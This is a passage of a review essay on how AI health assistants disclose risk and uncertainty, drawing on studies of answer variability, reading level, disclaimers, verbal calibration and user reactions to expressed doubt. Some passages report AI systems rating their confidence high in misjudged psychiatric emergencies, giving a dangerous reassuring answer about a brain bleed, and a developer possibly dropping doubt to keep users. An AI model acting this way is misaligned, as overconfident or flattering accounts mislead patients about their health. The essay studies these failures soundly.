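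They also point out that it is hard to find out afterwards what a chatbot told someone. A 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet consulted ChatGPT, replaced his table salt with sodium bromide, and was hospitalised with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors could not retrieve the conversation, so they never learned exactly what ChatGPT had written or whether it had included a warning. Mrs Hall's doctor would record what she was told. DeVerna and colleagues propose giving users a legal right to see their own health conversations with AI systems, which they could then show to a clinician.

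### The same question, asked five ways

In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested how much ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary. They submitted 50 patient questions from a medical consultation website word for word, with no personal details added.

The researchers tested GPT-5.3 Instant, the default for everyone with a ChatGPT account when the main tests took place in April 2026, and GPT-5.4, which was available to paying subscribers. They put the questions to each model through the ordinary ChatGPT website and through the API, which lets software query a model directly. In August they also put them to GPT-5.3 through ChatGPT Health, a version for health questions that can draw on a user's medical records. They asked every question three times by each route, always in a new conversation.

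| Average per answer | GPT-5.3, API | GPT-5.3, ChatGPT | GPT-5.3, ChatGPT Health | GPT-5.4, API | GPT-5.4, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 268 | 377 | 373 | 425 | 451 |
| US school grade | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7.4 | 10.9 | 11.8 |
| Answers that ask for more information | 54% | 76% | 91% | 77% | 52% |
| Answers with a disclaimer using "I can't" or "I cannot" | 10% | 6% | 1% | 42% | 25% |
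| Conditions, tests, treatments and referrals added | 5.9 | 6.7 | 6.0 | 7.4 | 6.7 |

The website's and the API's answers differed mostly in presentation. The website's answers were longer with both models, but they were easier to read and more heavily formatted than the API's with GPT-5.3, and harder to read and less formatted with GPT-5.4. A researcher who tests only the API could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about what users see, and a new model could make even a correct conclusion out of date.

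In the table, the reading level of answers also seems to depend on which model a person uses, which has nothing to do with their health. On the website, a subscriber using GPT-5.4 got text almost four school grades harder than someone using the default model. Neither model's average met the recommended level of fourth to sixth grade mentioned in AHRQ's toolkit. Pu and colleagues did not set out to compare the two models, and GPT-5.4 also used web search and a longer reasoning process, so the gap does not have a single explanation.

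The medical content varied less. The researchers listed every condition, test, treatment and referral that an answer mentioned but the question did not. For each pair of answers, they then calculated what share of the items on either list appeared on both. For GPT-5.3, this share averaged about 65% when both answers came from the website or both from the API, and about 62% when one came from each.

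But if two women typed the same question into ChatGPT on the same afternoon, 65% overlap would mean that about a third of the conditions, tests, treatments and referrals mentioned appeared in only one of their answers. GPT-5.4 also cited web pages, and two of its answers by the same route shared only 17–18% of them. In *McCulloch*, the family's lawyer worried that what patients were told would depend on which doctor they saw, and what an assistant tells them may depend on chance.

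A missing item may not be important, and some of the variation may come from how the researchers extracted the lists. They used GPT-5.4, with instructions that clinicians had reviewed. They also did not measure how confidently the answers were worded, so an answer saying that a medicine "may" help and one saying that it "will" help would both have counted as mentioning the same treatment.

This random variation complicates any test of whether assistants treat people differently. Suppose a researcher asks about a treatment once as a woman with a degree in molecular biology and once as a woman who left school at sixteen, and only the first answer mentions a doubt. The difference could easily be chance. The researcher would have to submit both versions many times and compare how often the answers to each mention the doubt.

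### When the assistant knows who is asking

Pu and colleagues did not use connected records, earlier conversations or personal settings, all of which can affect answers in ordinary use. They mention a recent lawsuit in which a man alleges that ChatGPT adapted its health answers to his religious identity and did not recommend immediate care when he had a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. If the allegations are true, the answers changed in substance as well as style. But these are only one side's claims, and outside researchers cannot reproduce the personal settings through the API.

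Which version of ChatGPT answers can also depend on whose health the question is about. The researchers selected ChatGPT Health for all 50 questions, but it did not activate for eight, all of which were about someone else. A father may therefore get the health version when he asks about his own rash and the standard version when he asks about his daughter's. This probably makes little difference to what he learns. For the 42 questions that did activate ChatGPT Health, its answers had nearly the same medical content as the standard ones and were about half a school grade easier to read.

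An anxious tone may also affect what an assistant discloses. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Jackson and colleagues of how language models put probabilities into words. The models were less likely to explain a probability when the user's wording was anxious or the situation was more severe.

If a model leaves out a figure because someone sounds frightened, that person may not learn how likely the feared outcome is. The anaesthetist in *Puranen* also kept quiet because his patient seemed anxious, but he had met her, whereas a model may be reacting to a few worried words. Leaving out the figure could also do harm if it would have been reassuring.

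DeVerna and colleagues cite research in which chatbots' health answers were substantially less accurate and less consistent in other languages than in English. A good translation changes only how an answer is presented, but if the answer in Spanish is less accurate, a Spanish speaker is getting different medical information. People who face language barriers are also among those most likely to have no doctor to check it with. DeVerna and colleagues also note that the quality of an answer can depend on how someone phrases the question.

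### Fewer disclaimers?

A disclaimer such as "I can't diagnose you" is the most visible way for an assistant to admit its limits. A 2025 analysis by Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou found that such medical safety messages had become less common in the output of generative AI models.

The more recent figures from Pu and colleagues show that the decline in disclaimers has not continued steadily from one model to the next. On the ChatGPT website, disclaimers appeared in 6% of GPT-5.3's answers and 25% of GPT-5.4's. They appeared in about 1% of ChatGPT Health's answers, but the difference between this and GPT-5.3's 6% was not statistically significant.

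These percentages can't be read as a simple continuation of the earlier trend, because Pu and colleagues counted only sentences in which the model limited its own role with the words "I can't" or "I cannot". They would not have counted "I'm not a doctor" or "only an examination can settle this", so ChatGPT Health could include plenty of caution and still score close to zero.

A disclaimer is also a poor substitute for a statement of uncertainty. "I can't diagnose you" is equally true for a user with an obvious cold and one with an unexplained lump, so neither learns from it how much doubt there is. An assistant could drop the disclaimer and be more informative by saying, for example, that most lumps like this are harmless but only a biopsy can rule out cancer. It could also keep the disclaimer and still present a weak finding as fact.

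### Writing at the reader's level

In *REPQA*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could write at a requested reading level. They gave 25 models 533 common questions about subjects such as smoking, sleep and cholesterol, and asked for answers at grade 6 on the Flesch–Kincaid formula with no medical jargon. Most of the models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the individual scores are now out of date.

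Ten of the 12 commercial models wrote more simply than requested in every category of question. GPT-4o's answers, for example, averaged between grades 4.3 and 5.6. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote less simply than requested, with averages between grades 7.7 and 9.4.

In a further test, the researchers asked four models to write for readers at four levels, from fifth grade to college. The models made their answers harder when asked to, but not by enough, and they fell furthest short at the college level. A biologist who asked for a college-level explanation would have got a simpler one, perhaps with fewer of the details she wanted.

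Qiu and colleagues checked whether the simpler answers still contained the facts by having another model use each one to answer a multiple-choice question. They then trained three small models to write more readably, rewarding them for staying close to a grade 6 reading level and avoiding medical terms. This training could make the answers less informative. Using Llama 3.1 8B's answers, the second model got 73% of the questions asking for advice right when the researchers had only requested plain language, and 65% after the training.

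The school grade rose only from 5.2 to 5.4 between those two versions of Llama, but the proportion of medical terms fell by about half. Some of the lost information may have gone with them. In one example, a trained model asked about cholesterol drugs named only statins and merged the other types into one vague sentence, though a patient who can't take statins would need the names of the others.

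Simplifying an answer does not always make it less accurate. The same training raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on advice questions from 70% to 75%, while the proportion of medical terms in its answers fell. Overall, Qiu and colleagues' results still support their conclusion that readability often comes at the expense of accuracy.

The multiple-choice test was better suited to detecting missing facts than missing uncertainty. If a model changed "may lower your cholesterol" to "lowers your cholesterol", the reader model could still pick the right drug. The school grade could also stay the same, as it did for the two versions of the tinnitus sentence.

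Models were also poor at judging what level a question called for. When the researchers rewrote each question to require more medical knowledge and asked the four models to identify the level, all of them did badly on the most advanced versions. Clinicians make similar mistakes when they guess a patient's health literacy. An assistant has an advantage here because it can ask users what they would like and rewrite the answer as often as they want.

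### Putting doubt into words

Even when a model has the right figures, it may describe them badly. Suppose a computer program estimates a patient's chance of cancer at about 25%. A doctor should sound less sure of that figure if the program's repeated estimates range from 15% to 39% than if they range from 22% to 28%. The patient needs to be told separately how likely the cancer is and how uncertain the estimate is.

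Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tested nine models on this task. They simulated a program's estimates with a beta distribution, a curve of probabilities between 0 and 1. They set the peak of the curve, *m*, which represents the likelihood, and a number *k*, which works like the number of earlier cases behind the prediction. Together these fix the two standard parameters of the curve:

α = *m*(*k* − 2) + 1

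β = (1 − *m*)(*k* − 2) + 1

With *m* at 0.25 and *k* at 50, α is 13 and β is 37, and about 95% of the estimates fall between 15% and 39%. If *k* rises to 950, the range shrinks to 22–28%.

The researchers combined ten values of *m* with ten of *k* to make 100 curves, and gave the models 100 estimates from each. The models had to choose one of seven phrases for the likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for the uncertainty, from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain". The scenarios included cancer, a severe allergic reaction to a drug, floods and restaurant recommendations.

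GPT-5.4 always chose the same phrases when given the same case again. Its phrases for likelihood followed the numbers closely, with a calibration score of 0.96 out of 1. Its phrases for uncertainty scored only 0.37, and no other model scored above 0.40. The models mostly chose "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain", whatever the figures. A patient whose estimate rested on the equivalent of 50 cases could therefore get the same description as one whose estimate rested on the equivalent of 950.

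The score of 0.37 makes GPT-5.4 look worse than it was. The calibration score measures how often a stronger phrase goes with a higher number, with a penalty for phrases the model never uses. The penalty has two versions, and a model that used only two of the seven phrases, but always in the right order, would score 0.36 under one and 0.53 under the other. Some of the phrases GPT-5.4 never used were extreme, such as "completely certain", which a cautious doctor might also avoid.

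The researchers also scored uncertainty by *k* alone, although the spread of the estimates depends on *m* too. With the same *k*, estimates near 45% are about twice as spread out as estimates near 5%. When the researchers scored the models on the actual spread instead, GPT-5.4's result rose to 0.57, still far below its score for likelihood. Giving the models *m* and *k* directly did not help, which suggests that the difficulty was in choosing the words rather than in the statistics.

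In an ordinary conversation, an assistant could give the range itself instead of picking a phrase from a list, so the experiment may underestimate what assistants can explain. Six of the nine models were small (eight billion parameters or fewer), and newer models have since succeeded GPT-5.4. The task also covered only the spread of a set of numbers, but a narrow range can still come from badly designed studies.

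An assistant may also be unsure whether its own answer is right. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, compared how sure models sounded with how often they were correct. They asked the models short factual questions on general subjects, and scored phrases such as "probably" or "I'm not entirely sure" based on people's judgments of how confident the phrases sounded.

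Most of the models, including GPT-5, did poorly. On one difficult set of questions, the confidence of GPT-5 mini's answers differed from their accuracy by an average of 48 percentage points. The model got only about 20% of those questions right, so most of the gap was probably overconfidence. When the researchers told the model to express doubt where it was unsure, the gap fell to 34 points. On an easier set, the gap fell from 25 points to 21.

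These were not health questions, and the models are about a year old. But if the same holds for medical answers, users who think to ask an assistant how sure it is will get a more realistic picture than those who do not. Patients who knew what to ask had the same advantage under *Sidaway*.

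## How do people react when an AI health answer admits uncertainty or warns of error?

An AI assistant can give a general warning, such as "AI can make mistakes" under the chat window, or express doubt about a particular answer. Either is useful only if it improves people's decisions, for example by prompting them to check an answer that turns out to be wrong. Many experiments instead measure something easier, such as how much people say they trust the assistant.

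### A longer warning

Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested whether a detailed warning works better than the single line "AI can make mistakes". They registered their hypotheses in advance and analysed the answers of 500 American adults recruited online. A baseline group of 116 saw only that line, at the bottom of a simulated chat window. The other 384 first read a series of cards, each describing one risk of language models, with an example of a bad answer in a health conversation and an explanation of what was wrong with it.

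The researchers randomly assigned people one of four sets of cards. Two sets took their risks from a general list of harms from language models, and the other two used a list written for public health. One set of each type also included cards on how the models work, which explained, for instance, that they generate text from probabilities. The general cards also used health conversations as examples, so the general and health-specific versions differed mainly in how they described the risks.

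Everyone then clicked through the same five conversations with ChatGPT, about diabetes, low mood, loneliness, arthritis and healthy eating. Afterwards they rated their trust in AI for health information on 11 items and answered one question about how confident they were in deciding when to use it.

People who had read the cards trusted AI less, with an average of 2.73 out of 5 compared with 3.13 in the baseline group. The difference was a little under half a standard deviation (d = -0.45). Trust was lower with the health-specific cards than with the general ones (d = -0.26). Explaining how the models work may have reduced trust slightly further (d = -0.21), but the main test of this was not significant (p = 0.071).

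The researchers had also expected the cards to make people more confident about when to rely on AI. Confidence averaged 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The cards made people less inclined to choose AI over a search engine for medical questions and for help living with a condition or impairment. They had little effect on that choice for emotional companionship, the only use for which people preferred AI whether or not they had read the cards.

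Someone who has just read several cards about AI's failures may give a low trust rating because it seems to be the expected answer. Every group in the experiment also saw some warning, so the results can't show whether "AI can make mistakes" has an effect of its own. In the study by Cox and colleagues, people did not trust a doctor less when he admitted more doubt, but he was talking about one diagnosis, while the cards described the failings of AI in general.

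### Who became more confident?

Zhou and colleagues asked two factual questions to measure how much people knew about AI. In the baseline group, those who knew least trusted AI most and were surest that they could tell when to rely on it. The cards reduced trust most among people who knew least, bringing their trust closer to that of the better informed. Confidence rose only among people who knew more about AI. It fell most among people with a low "need for cognition", who were less inclined to analytical thinking.

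These comparisons were exploratory, and the researchers made at least ten of them. Only the link between knowledge of AI and confidence (p = 0.001) remains statistically significant after a standard correction for multiple tests.

It is also hard to say which of these changes are improvements. Someone who knows little about AI and becomes less sure when to rely on it may have gained a more realistic view of her own judgement. Someone who becomes more confident may have learned something useful from the cards, or may only feel that he has.

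### Why less trust is not better judgement

Many participants wrote that people should check important information, but they rarely said what they would check or how. One concluded that AI "can not be trusted". Others learned something specific. For example, one participant had thought some of the example answers were fine until the cards explained the problem.

Suppose an assistant answers ten yes-or-no questions and gets eight right. A woman who accepts every answer will also get eight right. If a warning makes her ignore the assistant and guess, she will get about five. If it makes her doubt and check only the two wrong answers, she could get all ten. Her trust might fall by the same amount in both cases, so researchers can't tell from a trust questionnaire whether the warning helped her. They also need to know which answers were right and what people did with them.

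Ignoring a correct answer can be as dangerous as accepting a wrong one. For example, if an assistant correctly tells a man with chest pain to call an ambulance, he may not call if he has just learned to distrust it.

### "I'm not sure, but..."

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, measured people's decisions as well as their trust. They asked 404 Americans eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, and the researchers chose the questions so that half the answers were wrong.

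One group saw the answers with no expression of doubt. For two other groups, half the answers opened by expressing doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). A fourth group saw no AI answers.

| What people saw | Agreed with the AI | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
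| AI answers with no doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person doubt in half the answers | 74.8% | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| Impersonal doubt in half the answers | 77.6% | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |

When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, people's accuracy rose by about nine percentage points, almost entirely because they did better on questions the AI had got wrong. Impersonal wording had a weaker effect, which was not statistically significant.

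Even when the AI expressed doubt in the first person, people who had its answers did much worse than people who didn't on the questions it got wrong. Nearly everyone without AI answers searched the internet, while most people with them did not. This suggests that a wrong answer can stop people from looking for a better one, even when it begins with "I'm not sure". But the researchers made the AI wrong half the time, so the experiment doesn't show that people are generally better off without an assistant.

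First-person doubt also made people less willing to use the system, although it did not significantly change how competent or honest they thought it was. A company that chose the wording that made people most want to keep using the product would have rejected the version that helped them most.

### Doubt in the right places

Kim and colleagues added the doubts at random, so answers that expressed doubt were no more likely to be wrong. People in the impersonal group were about 15 points more accurate when a wrong answer expressed doubt, but about 12 points less accurate when a right answer did. These effects nearly cancelled out because half the answers were wrong. If the AI had been right nine times out of ten and had still expressed doubt at random, this group's figures would imply a loss of about nine points on the answers with doubt. The figures for first-person doubt would imply a loss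 of around two points.

This calculation is rough because it extends exploratory results to a much more accurate system. Still, it suggests that as assistants improve, adding "I'm not sure" to answers indiscriminately could do more harm than good. Assistants need to express doubt mainly where their answers are likely to be wrong.

Current models often fail to admit uncertainty or warn of error. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), researchers asked chatbots to judge how urgently people in written psychiatric cases needed care, and to rate their confidence in each judgement. The chatbots rated their confidence as high 95.6% of the time, including in all 23 cases where they underestimated an emergency. A user who relied on those ratings would have had no reason to question the mistakes.

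How strongly an assistant expresses doubt also affects how much people rely on its answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases. They relied on it 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 88% after "I'm sure it's". Every percentage is a multiple of four, so each probably comes from only about 25 judgements, but the gaps are too large to be chance.

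People reacted much less strongly in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, where they still agreed with more than 70% of the answers that expressed doubt. Some of that agreement would have happened anyway, since people who never saw the AI's answers reached the same conclusion 58% of the time. The answers also continued after the opening phrase of doubt and came with links, which may have made them persuasive anyway.

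### Showing people what to check

An assistant can also point to the parts of an answer that are most likely to be wrong. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a tool that ranks the doubtful claims in a long AI-written text by priority. For each claim, it explains what might be wrong and suggests a way to check it.

Eighteen people aged 18 to 26, all with university-level education, tried U-Lens and a simpler display that labelled each sentence as having low, medium or high support. With each display, participants could check five statements in one text before passing it on to an imaginary teammate. The texts were about people, historical events and science, not health.

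U-Lens clearly helped people decide which statements to check. With it, they wasted an average of 0.13 of their five checks on statements that contained no error, compared with 1.75 with the simpler display, and they finished in about 22 minutes instead of 29. They also judged correctly whether a statement was accurate more often, in 72.5% of checks compared with 62.5%. But the study was so small that this difference could be chance, so Mei and colleagues could not establish that the tool helped people reach the right conclusion.

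Six participants worried that reading this way was fragmented or too narrow, and one admitted not reading the unmarked parts very carefully. This could be dangerous in a health answer if the tool marked a doubtful statistic but missed a wrong dose.

People who had read the risk cards often knew that they should check something but not what, and this approach does address that problem. An assistant answering a question about a new medicine could say that it is unsure of the maximum dose and that the leaflet in the box lists it. Even someone who knows very little about language models could act on that.

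### From a correct answer to a correct decision

Even an assistant that can produce the right answer may not help the person using it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 British adults written medical scenarios and asked them to imagine being the patient at home. Participants named the conditions they might have and chose what to do, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

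When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and worse at identifying conditions.

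Some of the information never reached the models. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message gave only part of what the model needed. In seven of those 16, the person added more symptoms later. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between a patient's vague concern and a clinically usable description the "preformulation gap". Doctors close this gap by asking questions, because patients may not know which symptoms matter.

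People also often left out relevant conditions that the models had suggested. The models mentioned one in 66% to 73% of conversations, about twice as often as people included one in their final answers. On average a model suggested 2.21 conditions, only 34% of which were correct, and people were not much better than chance at picking out the right ones. Two people seemed to treat the model as human when they explained their choices, with comments such as "the AI seemed pretty confident".

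Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* quotes Adam Mahdi, one of the researchers, as saying "AI has the medical knowledge, but people struggle to get useful advice from it". That describes the results on identifying conditions well, but it is less true of the advice on what to do, which the models often got wrong even when given all the facts.

Bean and colleagues did not vary how the models expressed uncertainty, but one pair of conversations shows that a routine caution can achieve little. Two people described symptoms of a bleed around the brain to GPT-4o in very similar terms. According to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), it told one to go to the emergency room. It told the other that they "might" have a migraine or tension headache, and advised them to rest in a dark room and consult a professional if the symptoms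 persisted or got worse.

The dangerous answer used a word that expressed doubt and suggested seeking help, but nothing in it would have made the person think of a bleed. Mrs Hall's doctor, by contrast, named the bleed and told her in what circumstances she should come back immediately.

The order of an answer can also obscure what to do next. *CARE-Bench* (2026) gives the example of a user who writes only that they feel dizzy. The reply contains relevant medical information, but its most useful part, a question about the symptoms, comes at the very end, and someone who is dizzy may not read that far.

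The models in the British study date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. But *CARE-Bench* cites a 2026 study in which ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too urgent in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. Developers also can't assume that a model with more medical knowledge will help people more. When Bean and colleagues had language models play the patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in about 61% of conversations, far more often than real people did.

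### Patients who are really ill

The people in these experiments had no symptoms and lost nothing by being wrong. In the British study they could read a description of their illness, whereas real patients have to notice their symptoms and describe them, possibly while in pain. Real patients also have more reason to ask a second question or check the answer. They might therefore do better or worse than the participants, and might respond to "I'm not sure" by checking more carefully or by panicking.

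The experiments on warnings and expressions of doubt also lasted a single session. Someone who sees the same warning every day for a year may stop noticing it. If the assistant expresses doubt mainly when it is wrong, users may learn to take its doubts seriously, but only if they find out which answers were wrong. *More than Decision Support* (2026) follows patients' use of language models over time and collects their conversations, along with their accounts of how the model affected their emotions and what their doctors said. Such a study can record what happens during a real illness, but researchers would also have to vary the warning to find out whether it helped.

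People with low literacy are largely missing from this research. At most eight of the 500 people in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues had left school without a diploma, and the researchers acknowledge that people with low health or digital literacy may be most at risk of relying on AI too much or too little. Kim and colleagues accepted only workers who had completed at least 2,000 online tasks. Bean and colleagues matched their groups to the demographics of the British population, but everyone had to speak English and use a website for paid research. Researchers could test AI answers on patients in a clinic waiting room, as Johnson and colleagues did with their videotapes, and read the answers aloud to those who find reading difficult.

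## Which of medicine's disclosure rules should AI assistants follow?

Courts and professional bodies wrote medicine's disclosure rules for doctors, who examine their patients, know who they are and can usually see them again. An AI assistant often can't do any of this, so a rule that works for doctors may work badly for an assistant. To decide whether an assistant should follow a rule, we can ask why doctors have it and whether that reason also applies to the assistant.

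### How an assistant's position differs from a doctor's

A doctor can press a patient's painful calf and compare it with the other one, but an AI assistant has only what the patient types or uploads, and it may not notice what is missing. In *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026), researchers told six language models not to assume anything about a patient's condition that they couldn't observe, and to describe what to look for or ask for clarification instead. The models still made errors on an average of 47.5% of the 171 questions. Even the best combination of model and background information had an error rate of 28.1%. None of the six was its developer's most capable model, so the strongest assistants may do better.

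An assistant also can't be sure who is asking. The woman with the sore calf may be asking on her mother's behalf, or may actually be a fourteen-year-old girl. If she is frightened, her words may show it, but in a text conversation the assistant can't see her hands shake or notice that she has stopped listening.

A doctor who is worried about a patient can call her the next day, but an AI assistant often can't find out what happened after the conversation ended. A doctor whose advice harms a patient may also be sued or lose his licence, whereas malpractice and licensing rules don't cover consumer chatbots.

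The last difference is scale. A doctor who becomes too reassuring affects his own patients, while a developer that changes how its assistant answers affects every query at once. This makes a bad policy more dangerous, but the developer can also test a policy before adopting it and correct it for everyone on the same day, which nobody can do with a country's doctors.

### Should assistants have a doctor's duties?

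On one view, an assistant that does part of a doctor's job should have a doctor's duties. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes treating conversational agents as fiduciaries, which would require them to act in the user's best interests, as physicians must act in their patients'. Patients need this protection because they lack medical expertise and can't easily tell when a doctor is taking advantage of them. *A Medical Ethics Framework for Conversational Artificial Intelligence* suggests a "Hippocratic Oath for Chatbots", which includes truth-telling and informed consent. DeVerna and colleagues want legislators to extend physicians' malpractice liability to chatbots that offer medical guidance.

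The best argument for this view is that the user depends on the answer in the same way, whoever gives it. If bad advice leads her to stay at home with a dangerous illness, the harm to her health is the same whether or not the adviser had a licence. Some developers also invite the kind of trust that people place in doctors. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes products that are labelled "wellness" tools to avoid strict regulation but advertised as "clinical-grade AI".

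An assistant can't be sued or struck off, so somebody else has to bear these duties. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) assigns them to the developer, who controls how the assistant behaves and invites users to rely on it. The paper lists four duties: loyalty, care, good faith and candour. A conflict of interest breaches the duty of loyalty even if nobody is harmed. For example, a trustee who invests trust money in a business she profits from has done wrong even if the investment succeeds.

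In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people were less willing to use a system whose answers included "I'm not sure". On Lange's account, a developer that removed those words to keep its users would be disloyal to them, even if every answer were correct.

But Lange's theory covers only part of the problem. The duties he describes arise when people use an assistant for a long time and come to rely on it, so they might not protect somebody who asks a single question about a scan. The duty of candour also mainly concerns facts about the product, such as a change of model. It doesn't determine which facts about an illness the assistant should mention, so developers still need something like medicine's disclosure rules.

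### Or should they work like a reference book?

A medical encyclopaedia gives every reader the same page on brain haemorrhage, and those who want to know more can read on. On this view, an assistant should likewise give everyone the same facts, without judging whether a person is too anxious or uneducated to hear them, and leave adults to decide what to do with the information.

The closest published support comes from critics of cautious AI. *Artificial autonomy and algorithmic paternalism* (Hofmann, 2026) quotes one who objects that systems built to avoid all harm "implicitly deny the moral legitimacy of voluntary risk-taking". The critic meant cautious design in general, but the objection also applies to an assistant that hides a risk because the user might react badly.

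Hofmann adds that paternalism by an algorithm has no "pater", meaning no identifiable person who made the decision and can explain it. Users also can't tell whether an assistant is restricting them for their own good or for the developer's. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked cancer treatments by how much they lengthened life, not by the quality of that life. A patient who would give up a few months of life to feel better would get a ranking based on someone else's values.

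The comparison with a book is weak in one important respect, because an assistant writes its own sentences. DeVerna and colleagues describe a May 2026 ruling in which the Regional Court of Munich ordered Google to stop repeating false claims about certain publishers in its AI search summaries. The court treated the summaries as Google's own statements because they combine and rewrite their sources. It also rejected the argument that advising users to check the results removes Google's responsibility for them. The ruling is preliminary and contested, and it concerned damage to reputations, but a chatbot also rewrites its sources when it answers a health question.

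An assistant can't tell everyone everything, either, so it needs a rule for choosing what to include.

### Or should they protect people more than doctors do?

*Irresponsible Counselors* takes a more protective position, arguing that language models should not act as independent counsellors in mental health or medical diagnosis, and that children, adolescents and people in crisis need special protection from harmful advice and delayed care. It also calls on developers to test their products on these groups and publish the results.

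The argument is strongest when the assistant can't tell who is vulnerable. A doctor who sees that a patient is a severely underweight teenager can change how he talks about dieting. An assistant may get the same question, word for word, from her and from a healthy adult, so it may need to be more careful with both.

These measures limit the assistant's role without hiding facts. If an assistant says it can't act as a therapist, the user knows to look for help elsewhere. She has no reason to look when it leaves out a serious risk without saying so, because she thinks the answer is complete.

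### Material information, truthful answers and plain language

Doctors must give every patient a minimum of material information because the decision belongs to the patient, who may not know what to ask. Both reasons also apply to people using AI assistants. An assistant usually knows less about a user's education than a doctor knows about a patient's, so it has even less excuse for leaving something out on that basis.

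*Informed consent and bioethical advances in clinical settings* describes a method that would suit an assistant. The doctor starts with what a reasonable person would want to know, then talks with the patient to find out what else they need. An assistant can do the first without knowing anything about the user, and the second by asking questions.

The minimum disclosure should include what the assistant doesn't know about the user, if that could change the answer. It should also depend on whether the user has a decision to make. A patient who has just had a brain scan needs advice on when to return to hospital, but a student writing an essay about brain scans doesn't.

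The duty to answer questions truthfully applies to AI assistants with little change. People ask because they intend to rely on the answer, and a false one misleads them whether it comes from a doctor or a machine. Even laws and proposals that let doctors withhold information tend to keep this duty. *Practical dilemmas and communication reconstruction of patients' right to informed consent* recommends a limited therapeutic privilege for China, but would not let doctors completely conceal a diagnosis from a patient who asks for it. Polish law also allows some withholding but preserves the patient's right to know the diagnosis on request.

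A truthful answer can be "I don't know". An assistant may also refuse to answer, as a doctor would if a suicidal patient asked how many tablets would be fatal. An open refusal doesn't give the user a false belief about her health.

Using plain language with everyone makes even more sense for assistants than for clinics. Clinicians often misjudge the health literacy of patients they have met, and an assistant may have only one badly spelled sentence to go on, which a surgeon could have typed in a hurry. The assistant can write plainly by default and offer more detail, since getting a rewritten answer takes the user only a few seconds.

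### Requests not to know, and telling people in stages

Doctors honour a request not to know because patients are entitled to control what they hear. An assistant should honour it for the same reason, but it can't easily tell whose request it is. Mrs Hall's doctor checked by waiting until her husband had gone to move the car and asking her again, which an assistant can't do if the husband is the one typing.

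An AI assistant can limit any harm from withholding information by treating the user's request as easy to reverse. If a user asks for no statistics, the assistant can leave them out and mention that they are available. It shouldn't assume that she will want the same thing next month, when she may be choosing a treatment.

Some users want the assistant to decide for them. *An "ethics of strangers"?* (Björk and Hirsch, 2024) argues that a doctor may sometimes agree to decide for a patient he knows well, but that this is clearly problematic when he doesn't know her well, because he is less likely to choose what is best for her. The paper quotes the GMC's advice that a patient who asks a doctor to decide still needs to understand some basic information. When a user says "just tell me what to do", an assistant can recommend something, but it should include the facts the user needs to act safely.

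Doctors tell patients things in stages because people can take in only so much at once. This is true of an assistant's users too, and they can control the pace by asking for more. But a doctor who leaves something for the next appointment expects to see the patient again, while an assistant's user may never return. The assistant should start with anything that affects what the user does next, and say what it has left for later. When explaining a drug's side effects, for example, it should say in its first answer which symptom means the user should stop taking the drug, but it can leave the cause of a side effect until the user asks.

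### Withholding to prevent harm

Therapeutic privilege rests on the doctor's duty not to injure the patient. Developers have a similar duty, so they can't dismiss the reason behind the privilege, but an assistant lacks the means to use the privilege safely.

The first of the AMA's 2006 conditions for delaying disclosure was that early disclosure had to be clearly contraindicated. A doctor might establish this from an examination, a psychiatric history and a conversation with the patient. An assistant would usually have to infer it from a few messages, and the models in *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* often made unsupported assumptions about patients even after researchers told them not to.

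The doctor then has to monitor the patient carefully. Lange wants developers to monitor conversations too and have procedures for responding to signs of harm, but his proposal mainly concerns patterns across many users. Finding that an assistant makes some lonely people more isolated is different from checking on one frightened woman the next morning. Lange acknowledges that closer monitoring would also give the developer more power over her.

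The doctor must also have a definite plan to disclose the information later. An assistant that can't follow up with users can't carry out such a plan, and if the user doesn't return, the delay becomes permanent. The policy also suggested consulting colleagues, the family or an ethics committee. A developer could employ clinicians for this, but they would have to review the individual case, because they couldn't know whether disclosure would harm a particular user when approving a general rule months earlier.

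An ordinary consumer assistant therefore can't meet the conditions for delay, and it has even less justification for silence. Björk and Hirsch similarly think that withholding information to protect a patient is "almost never" acceptable when the doctor doesn't know her, because he can only guess what people in general can bear.

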